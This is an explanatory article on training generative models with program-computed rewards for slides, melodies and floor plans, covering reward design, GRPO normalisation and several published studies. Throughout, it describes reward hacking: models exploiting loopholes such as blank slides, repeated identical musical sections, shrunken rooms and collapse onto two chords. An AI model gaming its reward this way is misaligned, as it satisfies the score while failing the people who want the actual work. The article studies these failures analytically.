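# Programmatic Scores as Training Rewards for Creative and Layout Work, and Their Limits

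## What a scoring program can check when many answers are valid

Developers of generative models often train them against a program that scores their output. The program measures some property of a floor plan, slide or melody, such as whether two rooms overlap, how much of the slide is empty, or whether the tune runs to sixteen bars, and returns a number. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make higher-scoring outputs more probable. For language models, the method became established in mathematics and programming, where a program can usually tell a right answer from a wrong one. Creative and layout tasks have many valid answers. Ten competent designers asked to advertise the same concert would produce ten different posters, most of them usable, so a program could not grade the posters by comparing them with a stored copy of one.

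So developers score the properties that a program can check. A scoring function is a program that takes an output and returns a number, always the same number for the same output. The intended quality is what the people who asked for a poster want from it, whether or not any score captures it. Most problems come from differences between the score and the intended quality.

### Learning from a score

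A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution that its parameters determine. A model given the same prompt sixteen times will therefore usually return sixteen different outputs. It can generate layouts and music the same way by writing a slide as a list of boxes with coordinates, or a tune as a list of notes.

Supervised training raises the probability that a model will reproduce examples made by people. Reinforcement learning needs no examples, only a reward, which is a number for each attempt. The model attempts the task several times, a scoring function assigns the rewards, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This cycle often repeats for thousands of rounds. A reward of 0.65 for a layout doesn't indicate which box was in the wrong place, and the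 model can learn only from outputs it happens to produce.

The reward for training chat models usually came from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to predict which output people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI on a family of open models, kept that training objective but replaced the reward model with a program, and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verifiable reward comes from checking a known answer or a stated property with a program, called the verifier, that decides whether an output passes. In Tulu 3, a pass earned 10 and a failure 0. Half of the 29,946 training prompts were mathematics problems with an answer key, and the other half were instructions with constraints and no answer key. For each type of constraint, the developers wrote a function that tests whether a text satisfies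 it. The smaller model improved modestly, from 84.3 to 87.6 on a set of grade-school word problems and from 81.1 to 82.4 on constraint-following. The report also describes RLVR as a simplified form of older methods.

Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported large gains in mathematics with the same method. The team trained a model on two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for placing the reasoning between designated tags. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them in large training runs. They acknowledged that a dependable reward is hard to construct for writing. On tasks without a reliable signal, they used human-annotated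 examples and ran reinforcement learning for only some hundreds of steps. Work on tunes, posters and floor plans also has to deal with the lack of a dependable reward.

### Four kinds of scoring function

The simplest scoring function checks whether a response matches a known answer. For a word problem, the Tulu 3 verifier extracts the final number from the response and compares it with the label. A tune of eight bars, with eight quavers per bar and seven pitches to choose from, has 7^64 possible sequences, or about 10^54. Very few of them are worth hearing, but a scoring function that accepted only one stored tune would still reject every other good one.

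A program can instead check whether an answer has a stated property. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 training tasks that generate their own problems, including Sudoku. Their Sudoku verifier checks the rows, columns and subgrids against the rules and stores no solution, because a puzzle may have several. They also note that checking an answer sometimes takes far less work than finding one. This is also true of layouts. Testing whether any two of twelve rectangles overlap takes 66 comparisons, while arranging the twelve well may take a designer an afternoon. But the rules of Sudoku completely define a solution, while a poster can have no overlaps, include the date and use large enough type and still be ugly.

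A program can also score an answer by its closeness to a reference example, which is less strict than checking it against an answer key. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, using a reward between −3 and 3 that compares each call with a reference call on the tool's name, the parameter names and the parameter contents. Closeness is a useful measure here because a call with the right tool and one wrong parameter is nearly right. It is less useful for floor plans, because when an architect's plan is flipped left to right, its room-by-room overlap with the original may fall sharply, though the house is often just as good.

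The last kind is a frozen learned scorer. A reward model, or a judge model (a language or vision-language model that rates an output on request), returns the same number for the same output once its parameters are fixed and random sampling is switched off. That makes it a deterministic scoring function, but it has little else in common with the Sudoku checker. Its score is a prediction of what people would say, learned from outputs they rated, and doesn't verify any stated property. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), describes verifiable rewards as both deterministic and checkable by a program, and a frozen preference model meets only the first condition. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise separates automatically checkable signals from models of human preference.

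In practice, the word "verifiable" in a method's name is not enough to tell what the program measured. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) sorts the training tasks for an agent that operates computers by whether a program can verify the result deterministically. The verifiable category includes games, where a function can read the outcome from the game's state, but also web-browsing questions for which a judge model compares the agent's answer with a reference. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science questions. For tasks without a checkable answer, it uses a learned scorer that estimates how likely a response is to beat a fixed reference response.

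A frozen scorer may also become inadequate during training, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) pointed out, because the model's outputs drift away from the ones the scorer learned from. *DeepSeekMath* retrained its scorer as training went on, mixing in 10% of the earlier data. A rule that checks for overlapping boxes does not become outdated in this way, though it can be incomplete from the start.

### Combining several scores

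A layout has many checkable properties, so developers usually compute several component scores, each for one aspect of the output, and combine them into one reward. Most schemes are versions of

$$R = g\left(\sum_k w_k s_k + b\,c\right)$$

The sum is an average of the component scores $s_k$, weighted by $w_k$, so a high score on one component can offset a low score on another. The factor $g$ is a validity gate. It equals 0 when the output is malformed or infeasible (a file that will not open, a floor plan with no door) and 1 otherwise, so high component scores cannot compensate for failing it. The term $b\,c$ is an all-satisfied bonus, where $c$ is 1 if the output meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Because of the bonus, meeting the last requirement adds more to the reward than meeting the earlier ones.

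A component score can be all-or-nothing, or it can give partial credit for meeting some requirements or coming close to one. A plan with three of its four required rooms might earn 0.75 on that component instead of 0. Partial credit lets the algorithm distinguish a near miss from an attempt that fails badly, which matters early in training, when nothing passes outright. But it is useful only if the intermediate scores reflect real differences in quality. For research reports, the StepFun Team had a judge model mark each item of a rubric (a list of separate criteria) as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied, and found that the "partially satisfied" marks often did not match experts' judgments. The team merged the three marks into two and reports that training converged faster.

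Liu and colleagues found that when one component of a score is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. They recommend a conditional gate, which counts the easy component only once the hard one has reached a threshold. Many training set-ups also use a gate on length, giving zero to any response that hits the limit. The StepFun Team objects that this treats an unfinished answer as a failed one and so penalises long reasoning. They replaced the zero with an estimate of the reward the response would have earned if finished, and training stayed stable even when a fifth of responses hit the limit.

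### From rewards to updates

The algorithm in much of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of comparable size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt (64 in DeepSeekMath, 16 in DeepSeek-R1) and takes the group's own average as the expectation. Output $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

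$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the output more probable and a negative one less probable. When the reward arrives only at the end, every token in the output receives the same advantage, so a good headline on a bad poster shares the poster's fate. In the form that DeepSeek-R1 used, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big]$$

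averaged over prompts. Here $\rho_i$ is the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it, and the clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in a single round.

The last term is the KL penalty. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty counts. The penalty helps, even though it doesn't measure anything about posters, because the starting model already produces mostly ordinary, readable output, and staying near it rules out some of the strange outputs that might score well. When the Tulu 3 developers lowered $\beta$, their models drifted further and typically did worse on average across the whole set of tests. Guo and colleagues used a very small $\beta$ of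 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, which let the model move far from where it started.

To see how the formula treats a layout, suppose a model produces four slides for one prompt, and a program gives each slide two component scores between 0 and 1, one for freedom from overlap and one for share of space used. Slides A and B are both good but arranged differently. Slide C fills more of the page, but some of its boxes overlap. Slide D is blank, so nothing on it overlaps.

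| Layout | Free of overlap | Space used | Reward, equal weights | Advantage, equal weights | Advantage, overlap alone | Advantage, equal weights and a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −1.73 | 0.26 |
| D (blank) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.51 | 0.58 | −1.70 |

With equal weights, the mean reward is 0.6875 and the standard deviation is about 0.124. Training reinforces A and B equally although they look different, which would not happen with an answer key. If the program scored only overlap, training would reinforce the blank page as strongly as the good slides and discourage only C, the one flawed attempt at a real slide. Because a blank page is also much easier to produce than a good slide, the model could end up producing blank pages.

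A gate that gives blank pages zero fixes the problem with D, but it also lowers the group's mean to 0.5625. C's 0.65 is then above average, so the update reinforces a slide with colliding boxes. Adding a bonus of 0.2 for slides that have no overlap and fill at least half the page brings C's advantage back down to −0.03. The gate's effect would fade anyway once blank pages became rare, because an output's advantage depends on the other outputs in its group.

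### Tied groups and lost distinctions

Suppose all four slides had scored 0.8. Every difference from the mean would be zero, and so would the standard deviation, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Standard implementations set the advantages to zero in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. The group then gives GRPO no signal from the reward, whether the tied slides are all excellent or all blank. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when every advantage is zero, the reward part of the objective is zero whatever the model's parameters, so its gradient is also zero and only the KL penalty remains.

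*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantage signal vanished and the KL term dominated the updates. Zeng and colleagues follow the common practice of discarding prompts whose outputs all earn the same reward, then sampling more until the batch is full. This takes extra computing time, so their system also makes the problems harder as the model improves. For layouts, ties mean that a check is either too easy (everything passes) or too strict (nothing does). When a check is too strict, partial credit can restore differences in reward for the model to learn from.

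Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the gap between rewards. Rewards of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 give advantages of 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, the same as when overlap alone was scored. A difference of 0.01, which may be only a rounding artefact in the scoring program, therefore changes the model as much as a serious fault would. Liu and colleagues show the same problem with two pass-or-fail rewards and two outputs. There are six possible pairs of totals but only two distinct patterns of advantage, so when one output passes neither check, the other gets the same credit for passing both as for passing one.

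Adding the components before normalising loses more information. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves that the update then depends only on the weighted total, not on how an output traded one component against another. *Decomposer* (2026), on converting symbolic music into programs, adds that a component whose scores vary widely can dominate the sum even when the others have substantial weights. In the four-slide example, space used varies more than overlap (standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.22), so the blank page ends up far below the colliding one. Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each component separately before adding them. With equal weights, and before a final rescaling across the batch, that gives A and B 0.46, C −0.37 and D −0.54, which puts C and D much closer together. In their own experiments on tool calling, mathematics and code, GDPO consistently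 beat ordinary GRPO. The choice of normalisation therefore affects how much worse a blank slide scores than a cluttered one, although that judgement belongs to a designer.

### The score as a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of the quality they want, and every score in the slide example is one. Reward hacking means gaining reward in ways that do not serve the intended quality, or that damage it. The blank page under an overlap-only score is a simple example. It is also an accepted error, an output that passes the verifier but fails the task. In an early real case, some of the Tulu 3 models that had drifted furthest from their starting point during constraint-following training produced visibly over-optimised text. Formal accounts of reward hacking try to establish when it must happen. A separate concern is that even an accurate score may narrow the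 range of what a model produces. Checks can also reject good work, though this gets less attention. *Tulu 3* reports that accepting three answer formats instead of one on competition mathematics sometimes raised a model's score by up to 10 points, which means the strict check had been marking correct answers wrong. Similarly, in design, a rule against overlap will penalise a headline deliberately set across a photograph. Developers can look for accepted errors with an audit, in which people or a stronger test check a sample of the outputs that passed, but this will not find good work that was rejected, such as the headline.

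## Melodies written to stated musical constraints

A request for a tune can specify, for example, sixteen bars of 6/8 in D minor, ending on the tonic. A program can check each of these requirements because a written score gives the pitch and length of every note. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, used such checks as the only reward for training a general-purpose language model. They call the method MusicRLVR and its test set MusicConstraintBench. The main version of the training used no example tunes, and nobody rated the output.

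### Eight checks on a score

The model writes in ABC notation, a plain-text format common in folk-music archives. Letters stand for pitches, a digit after a letter multiplies the note's length, and vertical lines separate the bars. Header lines give the metre, the key and the default note length. The music21 software library converts this text into notes with pitches and durations, and the checks run on those notes.

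| Constraint family | Typical request | What the program tests |
|---|---|---|
| Key | D minor | The key label matches, and an automatic analysis of the notes is compatible with it |
| Metre | 6/8 | The time signature matches, and every bar adds up to it |
| Length | 16 bars | The number of non-empty bars, with no incomplete bar at either end |
| Range | G3 to A5 | Every pitch lies within the limits |
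| Final note | E, any octave | The last sounding note has that name |
| Rhythm | Quavers and crotchets only | Every duration is in the permitted set, and there are no rests |
| Leaps | None above a major sixth | The interval between each pair of neighbouring notes |
| Form | AABA in four-bar units | Units with the same letter match note for note, and units with different letters differ |

A validity gate first rejects any output that music21 cannot parse, that contains repeat signs or chords, or that has fewer than eight notes or fewer than four bars. The prompt forbids repeat signs, although they are the usual way to write a form such as AABB. ChatMusician, a model trained on real ABC tunes, passed the gate on 15.8% of requests for a specific form, mainly because it used repeat signs.

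Liu and Tang tested the checks on 32 scores with known properties, and every verdict was correct. But the checks cover only the stated constraints, so a repetitive melody can pass. One of their sample outputs meets four constraints: 3/4 time, eight bars, a last note of E, and only quavers and crotchets. It repeats the bars `B2 B2 AG`, `E2 E2 DE` and `F2 F2 ED`, all with the same rhythm, until it stops at bar eight, partway through the pattern. The form check can also be too strict. Composers often vary a section when it returns, and the program would reject the variation.

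### The key check

Key is the hardest of the eight constraints to check. The simplest program would read only the label in the header, so a model could earn the reward through a false acceptance by writing a tune in C major and labeling it "G major".

The alternative is to ignore the label and estimate the key from the notes, by comparing how much each pitch occurs with a typical profile for each key. Liu and Tang tried this on 400 traditional Irish tunes, and the estimate agreed with the printed key on only 0.750 of them. As a reward, it would have turned away a quarter of a collection of real tunes, which is false rejection on a large scale. (The label-only check scores a perfect 1.000 on the same tunes, but only because the printed label is the reference answer. Honestly labelled tunes can't show how easy a check is to cheat.)

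More than half of the disagreements involved relative keys, which are a major and a minor key with the same seven notes, such as G major and E minor. The final check therefore requires the label to match the request and the analysis to return either the requested key or its relative. This raises agreement to 0.890.

If the printed labels are right, the check still wrongly rejects 44 of the 400 real tunes. It also wrongly accepts a tune labelled G major whose notes centre on E minor, though this kind of error seems to matter little in practice. When Liu and Tang rescored saved outputs without the tolerance for relative keys, no untrained model's score fell by more than 0.060 on any test suite, and the score of a MusicRLVR model from an earlier series of runs fell by at most 0.030.

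### The reward

An output that fails the gate earns 0. Any other output, for a request with $k$ constraints, earns

$$R = 0.7 \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j + 0.3\,A$$

where $s_j$ is the credit for constraint $j$ and $A$ is 1 if every constraint holds and 0 otherwise. A tune that meets two of three constraints, with no credit for the third, earns 0.7 × 2/3 ≈ 0.467. Meeting one earns 0.233 and meeting all three earns 1, so the last constraint is worth more than twice as much as either of the others. A binary reward, which pays only for $A$, would give the first two tunes nothing.

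Seven of the families give all-or-nothing credit. Form gives partial credit, with 0.7 for the share of bars that repeat where they should and 0.3 for contrast between the A and B units. This leaves a loophole, because a tune that plays the same four bars four times has perfect repetition and no contrast, and still gets 0.7 of the form credit. If it also meets two other constraints, its reward is 0.63.

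### What training changed

Liu and Tang used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 6,000 machine-written requests with one to three constraints each. Training ran for 300 updates of 48 tunes each and took under four hours on three accelerators.

MusicConstraintBench has 2,180 items in eight suites, and a model solves an item only if its tune passes the gate and meets every constraint. The abstract reports that training raised the share of items solved from 0.160 to 0.797 on the Mixed suite, which has 300 items with one to four constraints each. The paper's detailed counts instead give 242 of 300, or 0.807, and attribute 0.797 to a comparison run trained with binary reward. The gain is large by either figure. The best model without this training, Llama-3.1-70B, reached 0.380, though the comparison included none of the leading proprietary models.

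Some of the gain came from learning the format. The untrained model passed the gate on about half of the Mixed items, and the trained model passed it on all of them. Among tunes that passed, the share meeting every constraint rose from roughly 0.31 to 0.81. However, 201 of the 300 Mixed prompts appear word for word in at least one of the two training sets that Liu and Tang built.

The Unseen suite is a stricter test because it pairs constraint families that never occurred together in training, such as final note and form. That pair takes some planning. The last bar of an AABA tune must repeat bar four, so the model has to settle the ending twelve bars early. The trained model solved 59.5% of this suite, up from 4.0% before training. On the Edge suite, which uses unfamiliar values such as 5/4 time or 24 bars, the share solved rose from 1.0% to 31.0%.

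Success falls steeply as constraints accumulate:

| Constraints requested | Qwen3-4B, untrained | Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | Qwen3-4B, MusicRLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.243 | 0.630 | 0.992 |
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.212 | 0.673 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.406 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.044 | 0.419 |

The rows combine different mixes of suites, which probably explains why four constraints appear no harder than three. On separate suites with five, six and seven constraints, the trained model scored 0.230, 0.160 and 0.087.

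If the constraints didn't interfere with one another, a model that meets one constraint 99.2% of the time would meet four about 97% of the time. On the High-k suite, which asks for four constraints with familiar values and pairings, the trained model met all four only 57.5% of the time. It tends to miss just one constraint, though, as it did in 48 of the 58 Mixed items it failed.

The skill also depends on how requests are worded. When Liu and Tang rephrased 400 requests without changing their meaning, the trained model's score dropped from 0.900 to 0.777, and on Mixed requests in Chinese it fell from 0.807 to 0.553. Training on three English wordings removed most of the first drop but lowered the Mixed score to 0.740.

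### Which parts of the reward mattered

Liu and Tang retrained the model several times, changing one part of the reward each time.

| Reward | All 2,180 items | High-k suite |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| Binary reward only | 0.545 | 0.469 |
| No bonus for meeting everything | 0.553 | 0.494 |
| Partial credit for outputs the gate rejects | 0.534 | 0.469 |
| Average credit and bonus weighted 0.5 each | 0.502 | 0.406 |

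Graded credit helped mainly at the start. During the first 50 updates, 55.0% of groups were tied under binary reward, compared with 30.7% under graded credit. In the last 50 updates, both figures were 82.3%, because by then most groups succeeded outright.

The gate experiment removed only part of the gate. Outputs that music21 couldn't parse still scored zero, and rejected outputs never received the bonus. Even so, giving partial credit to tunes with repeat signs, or to fragments too short to count as tunes, lowered the score on all eight suites.

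These differences are less certain than they appear in the table. The 0.5 weighting lies between the binary reward and the full one, yet it scored below both, which is hard to explain except by chance variation between training runs. Each variant was trained only once, and the reported significance tests compare items, so they do not measure variation between runs. Evaluation is also noisy. One model from the earlier series scored 0.663 and then 0.703 on Mixed under identical settings. There is strong evidence that rewards from a program can teach joint compliance, since even the binary version raised the small model's overall score from 0.068 to 0.545, but much weaker evidence for this particular mixture of credit and bonus.

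The form loophole also appeared in the earlier series, whose runs started from a copy of the model that had first learned to imitate Irish tunes. With the standard weights, 15 of 120 form outputs consisted of four identical units. The count was 65 when the weight on average credit was 0.5, and 74 when it was 1.0. Liu and Tang then tried a formula that gave such outputs no form credit, but about three quarters of the outputs were still four identical units. The formula also changed the credit for contrast, so the cause is unclear. The main run, which skipped the imitation stage, solved 116 of the 120 form items.

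The checks can also be useful without reinforcement learning, because a developer can sample many tunes from the untrained model and keep one that passes. With 64 samples per request, this reached 0.637 on Mixed, while the model trained with reinforcement learning reached 0.807 with a single sample. Taking more samples also improved the trained model's score, to 0.897 with eight and 0.937 with 64. A model that had only imitated verified Irish tunes scored lower on the first attempt, at 0.477, but higher with 64 samples, at 0.973. The reward therefore made a compliant first attempt much more likely, but it gave no advantage over imitation when many attempts were allowed.

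### Compliance and musical quality

Liu and Tang ran no listening test. The closest substitute in their appendices is a statistical comparison of the outputs with 299 real Irish tunes. None of the real tunes used three pitches or fewer, while 22.9% of the trained model's outputs did (28.9% before training). On average, 82.8% of the first eight bars were distinct in the real tunes, compared with 38.1% for the trained model and 44.9% before training. Some of this repetition was requested, but even on items with no form constraint, the trained model's figure was only 41.0%.

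Training a larger model, Qwen3-8B, with the same reward made its tunes more repetitive. The share of tunes in which more than half of the notes repeated the previous pitch rose from 40.6% to 52.0%, compared with 0.7% for real tunes. Repeating a note is a safe way to stay in range and avoid leaps, and nothing in the reward discourages it. The reward does not always increase repetition, however, since the smaller model's share fell from 8.5% to 1.2%.

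According to the paper's ethics statement, the most likely misuse is "reading a compliance score as a quality score". That caution is justified, because a score of 0.807 means only that about four in five tunes had the requested properties. The study didn't measure whether anyone would want to hear them.

### Sequence Tutor

An older project, *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), did ask listeners. It began with a small network trained to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. The network's tunes wandered, and 63.3% of its notes were in passages that repeated one pitch excessively. *Sequence Tutor* then rewarded the network for following rules from a counterpoint textbook: stay in key, start on the tonic, resolve large leaps, introduce short motifs and repeat them later. Unlike the constraints in MusicRLVR, these rules were the same for every melody and represented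 a rough idea of good melody writing.

The team did not trust the rules on their own. They kept a frozen copy of the original network and trained the new one to maximise

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}[r] - D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $r$ is the rule reward, $q$ the new model, $p$ the frozen copy and $c$ a constant that sets the balance. The second term is a KL penalty, which here ties the new model to a network trained on real songs. Magenta's *tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016), a blog post from the Google project where the work took place, gives the reason: otherwise the model could learn some simple composition that exploits the rules. When the team did train on the rules alone, the frozen network gave the resulting notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what picking at random from the 38 possible actions would produce.

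With both terms, excessive repetition fell to almost zero and the share of notes in motifs rose from 5.9% to about 75%. However, in the two better versions of the method, fewer melodies had a unique highest note than before. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the relative size of the rewards, which subtracted 100 points for each instance of excessive repetition but added only 3 for a unique highest or lowest note.

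In 192 paired comparisons, online workers preferred all three versions of the method to the original network. The original was a weak baseline because it often got stuck on one note, and the comparison left out the model trained on rules alone. The ratings therefore support combining rules with data, but they can't show how much the KL penalty contributed to the listeners' preferences. The team called the rules an incomplete measure of success.

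### Learned scores for music

A developer can also use predicted listener enjoyment as the reward instead of rules. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) did this for a small model that writes piano music as note data. A program turned each output into ten seconds of audio, and a frozen model from Meta predicted, on a ten-point scale, how much people would enjoy it. That prediction was the reward for 200 rounds of GRPO.

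Fourteen listeners from a computer science department then rated excerpts without knowing which model had produced them. Training raised the average rating by 1.22 points from about 4.1 out of 10 (95% interval 0.61 to 1.83). The study is small, but it gives SMART a measured link between its reward and human enjoyment, which MusicRLVR lacks. The trained model wrote more notes, left fewer gaps and varied its loudness more.

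The scorer is still a rough measure of enjoyment. It often rated the trained model's outputs above recordings of real pianists, which Jonason and colleagues attribute to the scorer's limits rather than the model's quality. Average predicted enjoyment for the same ten pieces also ranged from 5.35 to 6.60 depending on which sampled piano played them. When the team trained for 1,000 rounds with no KL penalty, predicted enjoyment rose further, but the outputs became much more alike.

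A KL penalty may not be enough to prevent this. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained models to play chords under a live melody, using learned scores for how well the two fit together. They included a KL penalty and a rule against playing the same chord more than four times in a row, which a model can satisfy by alternating between two chords. A model trained this way still fell back on a few safe chords, and one musician complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

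Wu and colleagues added a second network that kept learning throughout training to distinguish the model's chord sequences from those in real songs, and they rewarded the model when the network classified its sequences as real. In simulation, this restored variety without loss of harmony, and removing only the second network reduced variety again. Twelve experienced musicians rated the new system higher than the earlier one for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had.

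## Floor plans with required rooms, connections and areas

A client's brief for a flat can list the rooms, their sizes and the pairs of rooms that need a door between them, and a program can check a drawing against each item. Lara, Milios and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used tests of this kind as the reward for training Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They also measured two properties that the reward left out, the accuracy of individual room sizes and the resemblance to real plans, and both got slightly worse.

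### From a brief to a reward

The model reads and writes JSON, a text format that labels each value. The input gives the number of rooms, the total area, and each room's type and size. It also includes a bubble diagram, a graph with a node for each room and a line for each connecting door. In the output, every room and door is a polygon, written as a list of corner coordinates in metres.

Training had two stages. The team first fine-tuned the model to reproduce real plans from their briefs, using RPLAN, a collection of 80,788 floor plans from Asia. They then ran GRPO with four plans per brief and the reward

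$$R = g\cdot\frac{r_{\text{conn}} + r_{\text{area}}}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{area}} = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{|A-A^*|}{A^*}\right)$$

The validity gate $g$ is 0 if the program cannot read the JSON or if any two rooms overlap, and 1 otherwise. For $r_{\text{conn}}$, the program works out which rooms the drawing connects and compares the result with the bubble diagram. An exact match earns 1, and errors lower the score. $A$ is the total area of the drawing, and $A^*$ is the total area in the brief.

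The team had first rewarded connections alone, and the model learned to draw tiny rooms that matched the bubble diagram but ignored the requested sizes. A score for total area penalises rooms that all shrink together. It does not control how the plan divides that area, as an invented brief for a five-room flat shows:

| | Brief (m²) | Plan A (m²) | Plan B (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 32 | 36 | 38 |
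| First bedroom | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Second bedroom | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Kitchen | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Bathroom | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 72 | 70 | 72 |
| Area score | | 0.972 | 1 |
| Average error per room | | 0.157 | 0.170 |

Plan A's total area is two square metres short of the required 72, so its area score is 1 − 2/72 ≈ 0.972. If all its doors are right, its reward is 0.986. Plan B adds the missing two square metres to a living room that was already too large, which raises the reward to 1 even though the room areas are now further from the brief.

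### Gains on scored properties, losses on unscored ones

Lara and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four tasks, each of which held out a different room count. For the eight-room task, they trained the model on homes with five, six and seven rooms, then tested it on 1,000 eight-room briefs, so it could not succeed by recalling eight-room layouts. Each cell below gives the result after supervised training alone, then the result after adding reinforcement learning.

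| Rooms | Share of plans with an overlap | Connection errors per plan | Average error per room | Distance from real plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 → 0.03 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 8.60 → 8.96 |
| 6 | 0.14 → 0.05 | 0.04 → 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.12 | 7.59 → 8.79 |
| 7 | 0.23 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.12 | 6.79 → 7.79 |
| 8 | 0.37 → 0.13 | 0.41 → 0.15 | 0.08 → 0.10 | 6.44 → 6.96 |

Reinforcement learning cut overlaps by about two thirds and connection errors by about half. Most of the total drop in connection errors came earlier, from supervised training. Before any fine-tuning, with three examples in the prompt, the same model averaged 6.89 connection errors on eight-room briefs.

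Lara and colleagues write that these gains do not reduce size accuracy, but it appears to fall slightly in their figures. The error per room rose in all four tasks. In the eight-room task, it varies between plans with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so an average over 1,000 plans should be accurate to within about 0.004. A rise of 0.02 is too large to come from the choice of test briefs. Differences between training runs are harder to rule out, because the team did not systematically repeat training with different random seeds. The five-room rise could also be mostly rounding. Still, the four models were trained separately, and the error rose in all of them.

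The distance from real plans also rose in every task, by 0.36 for five rooms, 1.20 for six, 1.00 for seven and 0.52 for eight. *HouseDiffusion* (Shabani, Hosseini and Furukawa, 2022), which describes an earlier floor-plan generator, reports spreads of 0.1 to 0.4 on the same measure, a rough guide to its noise. The rises for six and seven rooms are well outside that range, the rise for eight is just outside it, and the rise for five is within it.

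The model most likely got slightly worse at properties the reward did not score. Supervised training had taught it to reproduce the coordinates of every room, but the reward checked only the rooms' total area. During reinforcement learning, only the KL penalty discouraged changes to individual room sizes. The decline may have been small because training was short, as the best version was typically the first one the team evaluated, after 100 steps. A score for individual rooms would be easy to add, since the brief already lists their sizes and the team had written a program to measure the error.

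### A distance called "Diversity"

The paper labels its distance from real plans "Diversity", following earlier work on floor plans. The measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, FID. A program passes pictures of the real and generated plans through an image-recognition network, then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the network's features for the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$):

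$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and a model that copied the real plans would score zero. The review *Computer-Aided Layout Generation for Building Design* (2025) explains that the score reflects diversity only indirectly, because a set of very similar plans would match the real collection poorly. But the test uses one plan per brief, so a model that always returned the same plan for a given brief could score as well as one that offered ten alternatives. *GRE-Diff* (2026), a paper on a later generator, lists FID under similarity and reports diversity separately, which is clearer.

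Resemblance to RPLAN doesn't measure quality either. In *FloorPlan-LLaMa*, Yin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had architectural experts rate 14,000 RPLAN plans and 10,000 generated ones out of ten. The team sorted the plans into 165 categories by number of rooms, and 63% of the categories scored below 5. When the team trained a generator on a reward model built from these ratings, FID worsened from 15.92 to 16.72, but a panel of five architects and eight doctoral students in architecture gave the resulting plans the highest average score of any method. So the rise in FID in Lara and colleagues' study may not matter to a client, but the rise in room-size error is a departure from the brief.

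### Choosing the best of ten

For every result in the table, the model drew ten plans per brief, and a program kept the one with the smallest overlap, using connection errors to break ties. The training reward was also based on checks for overlap and connection errors. Lara and colleagues found that when the fully trained eight-room model drew only one plan per brief, 26% of plans had overlaps instead of 13%, and there were 1.89 connection errors per plan instead of 0.15.

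This changes the comparison with HouseDiffusion, which averaged 2.5 connection errors on eight-room briefs. The paper's headline figure is a 94% reduction, from 2.5 to 0.15, but HouseDiffusion's average is for direct outputs with no selection. The new model's single-attempt result is only 24% lower than that average. Shabani and colleagues had made a similar objection to an older system, whose best realism score came after a filter removed 90% of its samples. The newer paper gives no single-attempt results for the model with supervised training alone, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning improved the first attempt.

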